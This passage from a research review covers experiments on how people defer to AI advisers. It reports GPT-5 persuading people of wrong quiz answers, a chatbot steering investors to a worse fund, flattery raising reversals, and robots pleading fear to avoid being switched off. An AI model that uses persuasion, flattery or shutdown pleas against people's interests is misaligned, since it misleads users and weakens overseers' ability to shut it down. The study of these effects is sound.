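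The adviser's track record made a clear difference only when students received feedback. With feedback, 67% of students gave up their answer if the adviser had always been right, and 21% if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the rates were 38% and 48%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The bare statements showed a similar pattern. With feedback, 25% of students followed them when the adviser had a good record and 6% when it had a bad one. Jones and colleagues had expected a good record to help more in conversation, where an adviser can build rapport, but found no clear evidence that it did. Students may have learned whether the adviser's answers were worth following, and the arguments may have had a separate effect.

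These students had less reason to be sure than their 95% confidence suggests. Across all four experiments, 45% of answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Students who received feedback also learned that two of their own confident answers were wrong. It was reasonable for them to reverse when an adviser who had been right four times out of four disagreed, even though reversing was a mistake here. For students without feedback, whether it made sense to reverse depended on how reliable they could expect an unfamiliar adviser to be.

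### Language models compared with human advisers

For Experiment 4, Jones and colleagues recruited 386 American adults online. Some acted as advisers, and 263 made decisions after talking to either a human adviser or GPT-5. The decision-makers all received feedback. Their final question was one they had answered confidently, and their answer was equally likely to be right or wrong.

People ended up agreeing with GPT-5 in 83% of conversations and with human advisers in 65%, including conversations in which the adviser agreed from the start. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always disagreed, and the group sizes imply that overall about 71% of people reversed their answer with GPT-5 and 48% with a human adviser. In the first conversation, people reversed their answer in 83% of disagreements with GPT-5 and 50% of those with a person.

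The human advisers were ordinary participants who argued for a randomly assigned side, so the experiment can't show how GPT-5 would compare with an expert. GPT-5's messages were typically about four times as long as the human advisers', and it used mathematics in 59% of its conversations, compared with 13% of theirs.

Human advisers also argued poorly for correct answers, saying something false in 35% of those conversations, compared with 5% for GPT-5. One claimed that "Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall". These errors may be why a perfect track record helped GPT-5 far more than it helped human advisers. The experimenters didn't tell participants whether the adviser was a person or a machine, but 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 correctly judged it to be an AI, so its success didn't depend on being mistaken for a person.

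### Does trust only fall?

Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in language models and then lose it rather than gain it. In Experiment 4, the reversal rate for GPT-5 was 83% in the first conversation and 90% after four correct answers, a rise that could be due to chance. Students who received no feedback in Experiment 2 deferred about as often as students in Experiment 1 who had seen the adviser be right every time.

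Other comparisons in the same data suggest that people can also gain trust. The 83% comes mostly from conversations in which GPT-5 argued for the right answer, which tends to be easier. The group whose adviser was right half the time gives a fairer baseline, because the fifth conversation had the same mix of true and false arguments. That group's reversal rate fell from 74% in the first conversation to 55% in the fifth. Among people whose adviser had always been right, the rate in the fifth conversation was 90%. The increase from 74% to 90% is less certain than the fall, because it was no longer statistically significant when Jones and colleagues used a broader set of first conversations as the baseline.

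In Experiment 3, feedback also appeared to make students more likely to give up their final answer. Among students whose adviser had always been right, 67% of those with feedback did so, compared with 38% of those without it. With roughly 50 students in each group, a gap this large is unlikely to be chance. Some of it may have arisen because students lost confidence in themselves, since the feedback showed them their own mistakes as well as the adviser's successes. There is stronger evidence that people start deferring to a language model before it has a good track record.

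Even people who noticed that the adviser was unreliable couldn't tell why. In Experiment 1, some students had an adviser that was instructed to mislead them and was always wrong. They rated honest mistakes and instructions to mislead as about equally likely explanations, at 5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale.

### Arguments for true and false answers

Jones and colleagues tested whether true arguments persuade people more often than false ones. They pooled the conversations in which the model's track record gave no clue whether it was right this time. People reversed their answer in 81% of disagreements when the model argued for the truth and 71% when it argued for a falsehood.

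This advantage grew with people's initial confidence, from an estimated difference of about 1 percentage point at 50% confidence to about 17 points at 90%. Confidence made people much harder to persuade when they were right, but had less effect when they were wrong.

The advantage of arguing for the truth also seems to require a discussion. In Experiment 3, bare statements were no more persuasive when they were true, even though students had been confident about those questions. A conversation gives people reasons to examine, and some of the reasons for a wrong answer don't hold up. In the fifth conversation of Experiment 4, human advisers persuaded 65% of people when they argued for the truth and 33% when they didn't. For GPT-5 the figures were 78% and 63%, a gap that could be due to chance.

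GPT-4.5 sometimes abandoned the side it had been assigned. One question describes a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, and asks when the jar was half full. The answer is day 9, and when GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5, it gave up in 54% of conversations. The experimenters removed this question and some others before testing GPT-5, which never gave up in 702 conversations. On the remaining questions, GPT-4.5 had given up in 4.6% of the conversations in which it had to argue for a falsehood. People may therefore be less able to count on newer models to abandon a bad argument.

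*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that people who were unsure were similarly unprotected against false claims. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about, and a language model argued for or against it. Almost all the theories were false. The first of four experiments had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief started at about 55 on a 100-point scale. It rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The standard version of GPT-4o was about as persuasive in both directions.

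These averages don't show how many people changed their minds, but large changes toward the truth were more common than large changes away from it. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

Costello and colleagues also found two ways to limit the harm. When they told the model to use only accurate information, its arguments for conspiracy theories raised belief by just 4.6 points, while its arguments against them remained about as effective as before. Correcting the false claims in a later conversation also worked well. In the first experiment, it reduced belief by 19 points, to below where it had started.

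### Flattery, expertise and effort

Jones and colleagues found that the odds of a reversal were about 1.5 times as high when the model complimented a person's intelligence or reasoning. The odds were 2.5 times as high when the model's first message contained flattery, even after accounting for how the person had opened the conversation. The experimenters didn't vary flattery at random, so these results don't prove that it works. Flattery also isn't necessary for persuasion. On the same questions, GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5, and still persuaded most of those it disagreed with.

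People who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability answered more of the original questions correctly, but they were no better at resisting the adviser. People who enjoy thinking hard about problems resisted somewhat better. The participants were mostly students, and few claimed advanced knowledge, so this is weak evidence about real experts. It does suggest that general knowledge of a subject may not help much if a person doesn't examine the adviser's argument.

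### When correct answers earn money

Jones and colleagues didn't pay participants for accuracy. Participants also had no professional responsibility for the answers, and a mistake had no consequences for anyone. Someone with more at stake might well have thought harder or held out longer. The experimenters chose hard questions and told the model to win the argument by any means. They measured the effect immediately, so they couldn't tell how long it lasted.

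In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid participants for correct answers on a ten-question quiz. Participants took the quiz while chatting with either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for persuading them. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, participants chose it 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% with a human. Claude's influence declined over the course of the quiz, but the human persuaders' influence didn't.

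The quiz takers gave no first answer, so the results don't measure how often people reverse a decision. They do show that paying people for accuracy doesn't stop them from following a model's wrong arguments, and that Claude could be more persuasive than people who had a financial reason to persuade.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) compared people with and without payment. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. Their three experiments, with 1,372 participants in total, used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

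Participants with access to GPT-4o could consult it on each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. In the first experiment, people consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 93% of the time and wrong advice 80% of the time.

The 80% overstates how many people the AI misled, because many would probably have given the tempting wrong answer without it. Participants without the AI solved only 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 31.5% of the puzzles for which it was set to give the wrong answer, including those on which they never consulted it. They therefore gave 31% fewer correct answers on these puzzles than they would have without the AI. They were also more confident in their answers overall (77% compared with 65%), even though about half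 of the AI's answers were wrong.

In another experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants feedback, along with 20 cents for each correct answer and a chance to win $20. These participants rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for those who received neither money nor feedback. They also did much better without the AI, solving 64% of the puzzles compared with 42%, so more of them could recognise a wrong answer. The net share of correct answers lost to wrong advice was almost the same in both groups, at 29% with money and feedback and 28% without. These estimates are rough because each person attempted only one puzzle without access to the AI. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

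Shaw points out in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* that AI can also improve judgment. In his first experiment, access to AI raised accuracy from 46% to 71% when the AI's answers were correct.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Jones and colleagues made people choose between two answers. Outside such experiments, someone who isn't sure can admit it and look for more evidence. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether people still do this when an AI offers an answer.

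In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could skip any question. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, and the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always answered the questions wrong. Some participants could see the model's answer, while others answered without help.

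When people were not paid for accuracy, those working alone declined to answer 17% to 44% of the questions, depending on the experiment. Those with AI advice available declined 1% to 6% and gave fewer correct answers, 9.2% compared with 27.5%. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it averaged 76 out of 100 with AI advice and 30 without it.

Marcoccia and colleagues did not record people's first answers, so these experiments give no reversal rates either. But the fall in correct answers means that wrong advice must have replaced many answers that people would have got right by themselves.

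In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost anything by declining. The table shows the estimated share of correct answers that people lost because of wrong advice, with and without money at stake.

| Study | Payment for accuracy | Correct without AI | Correct when the AI was wrong | Net share of correct answers lost |
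|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, third experiment | No | 42% | 31% | 28% |
| Shaw and Nave, third experiment | Yes, with feedback | 64% | 46% | 29% |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, three experiments | No | 27–28% | 7–11% | 61–74% |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, three experiments | Yes | 27–33% | 14–17% | 41–48% |

Payment clearly helped with the film questions, although people still lost more than 40% of their correct answers. When they could choose whether to see the advice, they asked for it less often if money was at stake. They also declined to answer somewhat more often in two of the three experiments, but still far less often than people without AI advice.

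The losses were probably larger for the film questions because people couldn't work out details they didn't remember, whereas they could work through a puzzle and check the AI's reasoning. People also asked for advice on about five of the six film questions, while the puzzle solvers often ignored the AI. Since the film advice was nearly always wrong, the experiments can't show whether people would be as reluctant to say "I don't know" with an AI that was usually right.

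Decision-makers usually receive an objection without asking for it, and the last of the five experiments is the closest to that situation. The AI's answer appeared automatically with each question, so participants couldn't avoid it. Without money at stake, they declined to answer 1% of the questions, compared with 35% for people who saw no advice. With money at stake, the figures were 7% and 39%.

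## AI advice on money, giving and social issues

The quizzes and puzzles described so far had right answers that few people had a reason to care about. People might be less willing to change their minds when a choice affects their savings or involves their values. Experiments from 2026 give mixed results. In one, a chatbot caused investors to lose nearly half of their correct choices between two funds. In another, an AI adviser made no detectable difference to how much people gave to charity. In a third, people stayed about as confident as before when an AI disagreed with them about a personal dilemma. The most likely explanation is that the AI argued hard for one option in some experiments and hardly argued at all in others.

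### Choosing between two index funds

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked 2,300 people to set up a savings plan. Each person received 100 units of experimental money, worth 25 pence, in each of six periods. They decided once how much of this to invest in an index fund each period, and the rest went into an account that paid no interest. They then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. Provider A charged 2 units per purchase and took 9% of the final value, while Provider B charged 6 units per purchase and took 3%.

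final value = (amount invested per period − purchase charge) × (1 − final fee) × growth of the index

The index grows equally under both providers, so which one is better depends only on the amount invested, not on how the market performs or how much the investor dislikes risk. Someone who invests 100 units keeps 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 before growth with Provider A and 94 × 0.97 = 91.2 with Provider B. For someone who invests 45 units, A is better, at 39.1 compared with 37.8. The two are equal at 66.7 units.

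One group of 300 investors chose without advice, and 63.7% of them chose the better provider. In the other groups, investors exchanged messages with an adviser who had to promote one provider, picked at random. The adviser was OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, the same model presented as a chatbot from the investor's bank, another participant, or someone who reported working as a financial adviser. The human advisers earned £2.50 if the investor chose the provider they promoted.

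| Adviser | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, neutral | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot, from the bank | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Lay person | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Greubel and colleagues didn't record which provider people chose before the advice, so these figures aren't reversal rates. Compared with the group that had no advice, the neutral chatbot caused a net loss of 46% of correct choices when it promoted the worse provider, and a net correction of about 65% of wrong choices when it promoted the better one. The figures for lay advisers were 23% and 45%. The model was able to identify the better provider, answering correctly in 99% of 1,000 cases when the experimenters asked it neutrally.

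Professionals promoted the worse provider nearly as effectively as the chatbot did, and the difference could be due to chance. Only 200 investors talked to a professional, so the comparison is rough.

The chatbot succeeded without long debates, as investors most often sent just one message. It used much the same arguments as the human advisers, mainly about fees. Greubel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each conversation was on a nine-point scale, without telling it who the adviser was. AI advice averaged 6.2 and human advice 4.7. Adjusting for these ratings reduced the AI's lead from 12 percentage points to 2, though the lead was 6 points when the analysis also included measures of writing style. A model might favour advice it wrote, but ratings by a different model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave similar results.

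Provider B was better for investors who put 67 units or more into the fund, and 87.7% of them chose it without advice. When either chatbot promoted Provider A, only about 48% did. Greubel and colleagues therefore doubt that financial literacy is enough to protect people. But many of these investors may not have calculated which provider was better. Without advice, 72% of the investors who would have done better with Provider A also chose B, and Greubel and colleagues suggest that many people may simply have picked the lower management fee. If so, the chatbots may often have overturned a rule of thumb that happened to be right, which is easier than overturning a calculation.

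Choosing the wrong provider also cost investors very little. If the index grew at its average rate, someone who invested 100 units per period would lose about 6 pence out of a payment of roughly £2.50, and nobody would lose more than about 9 pence. Investors didn't know the difference was that small, so they may have taken the choice more seriously than it deserved. Still, the experiment can't show how they would treat a chatbot's advice about a pension.

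### Disclosing the bank's interest

In the bank version, another participant played the bank and received £2.50 if the investor chose the promoted provider. Investors knew that the bank's bonus depended on their choice, but not its size or which provider would trigger it. Greubel and colleagues expected this disclosure to make people more sceptical. When the chatbot promoted the worse provider, the disclosure raised the share of correct choices by only 0.8 percentage points. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 9, so the disclosure may have helped a little, but it didn't undo the 29-point loss.

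One reason may be that disclosing the bonus didn't tell investors which provider to choose. The provider that paid the bank might also have been the better one for them, and to find out they would still have had to compare the fees, which was the difficult part. More explicit disclosure may not help much either. Greubel and colleagues cite an experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which labelling products as sponsored didn't significantly reduce a chatbot's success in promoting them.

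Warnings can work in politics, however. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* tested a model that tried to correct people's misconceptions about policy. People who had read a strong warning about the model's political bias rated the model as 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive and were less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again. A political warning may give people who already have a side a reason to dismiss the whole argument, whereas most of the investors had no side to defend.

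### Splitting a possible prize with a charity

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered about 420 people in a lottery for £97. They asked each person how much of the prize to keep and how much to give to the Against Malaria Foundation, and promised to carry out the decision if that person won. Before deciding, 294 people stated a non-binding preference and then discussed the split, 144 with ChatGPT-5.5 and 150 with another participant. The rest decided alone.

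On seven-point scales, people rated the AI as more trustworthy than the human advisers (5.6 compared with 4.4) and more rational (5.8 compared with 4.5), and they found its advice more convincing. But they didn't give more after talking to it. The average donation was £25.80 with AI advice, £28.30 with human advice and £30.40 with none, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

The test statistics imply that, compared with no advice, AI advice could plausibly have lowered donations by up to about £10 or raised them by up to about £1. The experiment is good evidence that talking to the AI didn't make people much more generous, but it can't rule out that the AI reduced donations by a third. Maier and colleagues also calculated that the data were only 2.4 times as likely if AI advice had no effect as if it had one, which is weak evidence for no effect.

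The result provides little evidence about how people respond to an objection, because the AI almost never objected. Maier and colleagues asked it to advise people without giving it a side to argue. It affirmed what people planned to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. It never openly challenged anyone, while human advisers did so in 3% of conversations.

When the experimenters asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. But in conversations where it named an amount, it suggested £37 on average, about the same as the human advisers did. Maier and colleagues conclude that the model accommodated the user's perspective. People's stated preferences before the conversation accounted for roughly two-thirds of the variation in their final donations. A few changed their minds drastically, including one person who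 cut their donation by £96 after talking to the AI and another who cut theirs by £97 after talking to a person.

### When an AI disagrees about a personal dilemma

Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* (2026) describes an experiment on disagreement by Atakan Atamer and colleagues at the University of Michigan. They gave each of 482 American adults one of three hypothetical dilemmas: a conflict between a partner and family, whether to forgive a partner who had cheated, or whether to voice a preference that differed from a group of friends'. Gadget's introduction refers to "social issues", but the dilemmas were about personal relationships, not politics.

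Participants made a choice, rated how strongly they believed in it, and read an AI response that either supported or challenged their reasoning. Support made them more confident, but a challenge didn't significantly reduce their confidence. Participants the AI challenged were more likely to see it as machine-like and poor at understanding emotions, and were less interested in using AI for similar conversations. Atamer suggests that people may discount an AI that disagrees with them.

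Average confidence can stay almost the same even when many people change their minds. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) measures a "belief switch", in which a person changes sides, separately from a "belief shift", in which their conviction grows or weakens. In *What's the Difference?*, the experiment in which people diagnosed an illness with a voice assistant, people switched diagnosis nearly half the time when the assistant contradicted them. Yet their average confidence fell by only 0.09 points on the rating scale, while it rose by 0.96 points when the assistant agreed. Those who switched were slightly more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one (+0.24), and those who kept their diagnosis became less confident (−0.36), so the two changes nearly cancelled out.

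There may be a similar mixture behind the Michigan result. But a diagnosis has a right answer, and people may well switch less often on a question like whether to forgive someone.

Other evidence suggests that agreement strengthens people's views on personal matters. Cheng and colleagues at Stanford University had people talk to an AI about a conflict with someone such as an ex or a friend. According to WRVO (2026), people who talked to an affirming AI were 25% more convinced that they were right, and 10% less willing to apologise or change their behaviour, than those who talked to a non-affirming one. This comparison can't separate how much the affirming AI raised people's conviction from how much the other AI lowered it. People also preferred the agreeable AI (Stanford University, 2026), so those who can choose their adviser may avoid hearing objections at all.

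### Facts, values and how hard the AI argues

People have good reason to treat an AI's objection about values differently from one about facts. If a person and an AI disagree about which fund costs less, one of them must be wrong, and a person who trusts the AI's arithmetic should reconsider. Disagreement alone is weak evidence of a mistake when the question is how much to give to charity, because both may have the facts right and differ only in their values.

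But most decisions about values also depend on facts, and an AI can change people's beliefs about those facts. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked British adults how far they agreed with one of ten policy proposals, on a scale from 0 to 100. An AI or a person then argued for the proposal in a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, who included champion debaters.

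That 48% is close to a reversal rate on questions of value, although it would include someone who moved only from 45 to 55. It also doesn't show how many people would have crossed the midpoint just by answering the question twice. The AI seems to have outperformed humans because it supplied more information. It averaged 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the experimenters limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

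People will also act on such arguments. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models urge people to sign real petitions about issues such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, these conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points, compared with conversations on a neutral topic. In the first experiment, people also gave the organisation behind the petition 8 pence more from a small bonus. Larger requests can work too. In the study of policy views, an AI increased donations to Save the Children by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did, compared with what people gave without persuasion.

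The table compares the experiments on the features that might explain their results.

| Experiment | Right answer? | View recorded first? | Did the AI argue for one side? | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greubel and colleagues, funds | Yes | No | Yes, in a chat | Paid choice | 46% net loss of correct choices |
| Maier and colleagues, charity | No | Yes | No | Split of a possible prize | None detected |
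| Atamer and colleagues, dilemmas | No | Yes | Yes, in a response | Confidence | No significant fall |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, policies | Mostly no | Yes | Yes, in a chat | Stated agreement | 48% of opponents became supporters |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, petitions | Mostly no | Yes | Yes, in a chat | Real signatures | Up 13 to 20 points |

The AI changed many people's views on policy, so whether a question has a right answer can't be what decides if people change their minds. The investors were swayed even though they were choosing for real payments, so having money at stake doesn't protect people by itself. The converted opponents show that already holding a view doesn't reliably protect people either. The US military cadets had also chosen first, on how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians, which is purely a question of values. About half changed their choice after one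 recommendation. The main difference in the charity experiment is that the AI didn't argue for a particular choice. Maier and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the advice did take a side, encouraging dishonesty, and people became less honest whether it came from an AI or a person.

The Michigan dilemmas are the hardest to fit into this account, because the AI did disagree. The form of the disagreement may matter. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI tried to change people's minds while posing as either a person or an AI. People argued back less when they thought they were talking to an AI, apparently because they didn't expect to persuade it, so they thought of fewer reasons for their own view and gave way more. Being seen as an AI gave it no advantage when participants received a message they couldn't answer. If people in the Michigan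 experiment only read a response, the AI had no such advantage and couldn't address their doubts. The investors could ask questions, but most hardly did.

A second possibility is that people don't think an AI is qualified to judge relationships. The ratings of its emotional understanding fit this explanation, but people may have lowered those ratings because the AI disagreed with them. *A moral Turing test* found that people agreed with an AI's judgments more than with other people's in personal moral scenarios, and less in scenarios without a moral question. The experiment measured agreement with written judgments, so it doesn't show whether an AI could have changed people's minds. But it suggests that people don't reject moral views simply because they come from an AI.

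*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) includes participants' explanations for changing or keeping their answers when an AI disagreed. One person had considered an act categorically wrong until they read a reasoning model's argument that the people involved were all in the same position, so saving five of them could be right. Another wondered about the AI's opposite answer, reread the question and decided that their own answer was more moral.

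Changing someone's mind may also be a different task from getting them to act. In the petition experiments, the conditions that changed attitudes most didn't produce the most signatures. Conditions where people said they had learned more produced larger shifts in attitude (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85), but not more signatures. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that attitudes changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had. The AI had therefore mostly persuaded sympathetic people to do something they hadn't yet got round to, rather than to reverse a decision.

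## Machines that ask not to be switched off or left

A few researchers have studied what happens when a person is about to switch off or leave a machine and it asks them not to. Unlike in the experiments described so far, the person's decision affects the machine that objects. In two experiments, about a third of the participants left a small robot on after it said it was afraid. In an earlier experiment, everyone switched off a robot that begged to stay on. Companion chatbots that object to a goodbye delay people by an average of roughly 30 to 90 seconds, and most of those who reply still say they are leaving.

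Most objections of this kind are pleas that appeal to what the machine supposedly feels or wants. A person can give in to a plea and still think that their decision was right. By contrast, when GPT-5 argued with people about quiz questions, it tried to show them that their answers were wrong.

### A robot that says it is afraid

The best-known experiment is Horstmann, Bock and colleagues' *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (2018). In it, 85 participants, nearly all students, each spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot. They planned a week's activities with it and then answered its questions, such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. An experimenter in another room secretly chose the robot's responses from a script.

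With some participants the robot was sociable. It told jokes, talked about its birthday and claimed to have once eaten a pizza as big as itself. With the others it was purely functional. If they answered "pizza", it recorded the answer and moved on to the next question.

After the last question, the experimenter said over a loudspeaker that the computer needed time to save the data, and added, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot." The robot then called out to 43 of the participants, "Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared that it would stay dark, while it said nothing to the other 42.

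Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the plea (30%) left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 (2%) whose robot was silent. The plea apparently stopped about 29% of the people who would otherwise have tried to switch the robot off. Because the groups were small, the true difference between them could plausibly be anywhere from about 13 to 43 percentage points.

This isn't quite a reversal rate, because the announcement made switching off optional. Participants had not yet decided to do it, and their choice had no consequences. They later rated the announcement 2.9 on average, on a scale from 1 ("request") to 5 ("free choice"), though ratings varied widely. Anyone who understood it as a free choice could leave the robot on without defying anyone, and three of the people who left it on gave this as a reason.

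People who switched the robot off took an average of 10.0 seconds if it had objected, compared with 4.7 seconds if it had not. Timing began after the robot finished speaking, so the length of its plea doesn't explain the delay. Nearly all of the extra hesitation came from people who had interacted with the functional robot.

| Average time before trying to switch the robot off | Plea | No plea |
|---|---|---|
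| Sociable robot | 6.2 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
| Functional robot | 14.4 seconds | 4.3 seconds |

Horstmann and colleagues had expected the plea to work best for the sociable robot. They suggest that the emotional outburst clashed with people's impression of a machine that had until then only recorded their answers, and that people needed time to make sense of this. The experiment didn't test that explanation. Hesitation times in this group also varied a great deal, so a few very long pauses may account for much of the average. The sociable manner had no detectable effect on whether people left the robot on. People liked the sociable robot better, and those who liked it more felt more stress afterwards, but they didn't hesitate longer.

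People with very negative attitudes to robots switched the robot off about equally quickly whether or not it objected, and so did people with little interest in technology. The plea slowed down only those who were more favourable to robots or keener on technology. These results cover only people who switched the robot off, so they don't show whether attitudes affected whether people switched it off.

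All 14 people who left the robot on explained why, and some gave several reasons. Eight felt sorry for it, and one of them wrote that "as a good human" you don't want to make anyone or anything feel fear. Six didn't want to act against its will. Two wondered whether it would go on interacting with them, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised by its behaviour.

### When someone has ordered the shutdown

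In *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction* (Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi, 2024), 106 students in Hungary were told before starting a task with a Nao robot to switch it off when they finished. This instruction put them closer to the position of an overseer who has decided to shut down an AI system than a free choice would have. As they were about to switch the robot off, it asked them not to and said it was afraid of the dark.

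Őrsi and colleagues counted 35 participants (33%) as not switching the robot off, about the same share as in the experiment that made switching off optional, so the optional wording may not have mattered much. However, the count included everyone who told the experimenter that they didn't want to switch the robot off or didn't know what to do. The experimenter reassured hesitant participants that switching it off was safe and wouldn't harm it, and the description of the procedure implies that everyone eventually did so. The 33% therefore measures first reactions, and some of these people were asking for guidance rather than refusing. The experiment also had no group with a silent robot, although the earlier experiment suggests that few people would have left one on.

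The experiment also tested whether it mattered who had been in charge. Some participants had supervised the robot as it crossed a grid of tiles, telling it which moves it could make. Others had worked with it as equals, each checking the other's moves, and a third group had only talked to it about an imaginary route.

| Earlier role | Did not switch the robot off |
|---|---|
| Supervisor | 10 of 35 (29%) |
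| Equal | 13 of 38 (34%) |
| Conversation only | 12 of 33 (36%) |

These differences could be due to chance. Supervisors did refuse the plea more quickly than the others, and took longer when they gave in. Participants took 19.6 seconds on average to decide. *Ember-robot interakciók egyes pszichológiai aspektusai* (Őrsi, 2024), a doctoral thesis that covers the same experiment, adds that even the fastest group hesitated for 8 seconds on average.

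Participants who felt more tension or discomfort were more likely to leave the robot on, while those with more negative attitudes to robots were more likely to switch it off. This evidence is fairly weak. The researchers chose their statistical model after trying several, and attitudes made no clear difference when analyzed alone. They also measured tension after the decision, so the decision may have caused the tension rather than the reverse.

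An older experiment had a very different result. In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* by Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007), people spent eight minutes playing a colour-guessing game with iCat, a tabletop robot with a movable face. They knew from the start that they would have to switch it off afterwards, which would permanently erase its memory and personality. When the experimenter gave the order over a walkie-talkie, the robot begged to stay on. Its speech slowed as the participant turned the dial, like that of the computer HAL in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

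All 38 participants whose results counted switched it off. With that many people, a true refusal rate above about 9% would be unlikely.

| Experiment | Instruction about switching off | The robot's objection | Left on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horstmann and colleagues | Optional | None | 1 of 42 |
| Horstmann and colleagues | Optional | Plea that mentioned fear | 13 of 43 |
| Őrsi and colleagues | Order before the task | Plea that mentioned fear | 35 of 106, including the undecided |
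| Bartneck and colleagues | Order before the task and again at the end | Begging and disbelief | 0 of 38 |

Everyone switched off the robot that supposedly had the most to lose, so the harm people think they are doing can't be the main explanation for these rates. People may have complied because the experimenter repeated the order immediately before the plea, which left little doubt about what to do. The wording of the plea may also have mattered. The example Bartneck and colleagues give ("You are not going to switch me off are you?") expresses disbelief and doesn't mention fear, which moved many of the people who spared Nao. The robots, the participants and the rules for counting refusals also differed, so the comparison can't establish why the rates differed.

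How the robot had behaved during the game affected how long people hesitated. They took 34.5 seconds to switch off a robot that was agreeable and intelligent, 17.7 seconds for one that was agreeable but unintelligent, 15.3 for one that was intelligent but disagreeable, and 11.8 for one that was neither. An agreeable robot was polite, and an intelligent one made clever suggestions. The robot begged in every group, so the experiment can't show how much of the hesitation came from the begging. Each group had only 8 to 11 people. The times also include the plea and the time spent turning the dial, so they aren't comparable with the 10 seconds for Nao.

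### Robots that don't look human

Robots can also protest against other orders. In an experiment by Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz (2014), a robot protested when people told it to knock down a tower it had built. The closest parallel for an overseer is an AI that objects to undoing its own work.

Follow-up experiments suggest that a machine's protest can work without a human shape or a voice. In *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks* (2014), Briggs, Gessell and colleagues compared protests from a small humanoid robot and a non-humanoid one, and their initial results showed no significant difference in how people behaved. In *When Robots Object*, Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz found evidence that a protest in words can be useful even if the robot doesn't speak it aloud. This fits the drone experiment, in which a written disagreement changed nearly as many decisions as a spoken one.

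People may see a machine's shutdown as a kind of death even when the machine has no face or voice. In *It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025), 40 students sorted screws for about two minutes while an industrial robotic arm leaned over and seemed to watch. The experimenter then asked them to switch the arm off to prevent overheating. For half of them, all the motors cut out at once and the arm collapsed, as such arms normally do. For the other half, the arm slowly folded in on itself before the motors stopped.

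Of the 20 people who saw the arm collapse, 17 described the movement in negative terms, such as "dying" or "lifeless". Only 3 of the 20 who saw it fold up used such terms, and most of the others said it was going to sleep or returning to its place. People also rated the arm that folded up as more intelligent and more alive.

The arm never objected, and Oberlender and Erel didn't measure whether anyone refused to switch it off. Participants saw the movement only after pressing the button, so it couldn't have influenced that decision. It might influence later ones, since a person who found the first shutdown upsetting could be more reluctant to repeat it. If so, engineers could reduce that reluctance just by changing how machines move.

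### Chatbots that object to a goodbye

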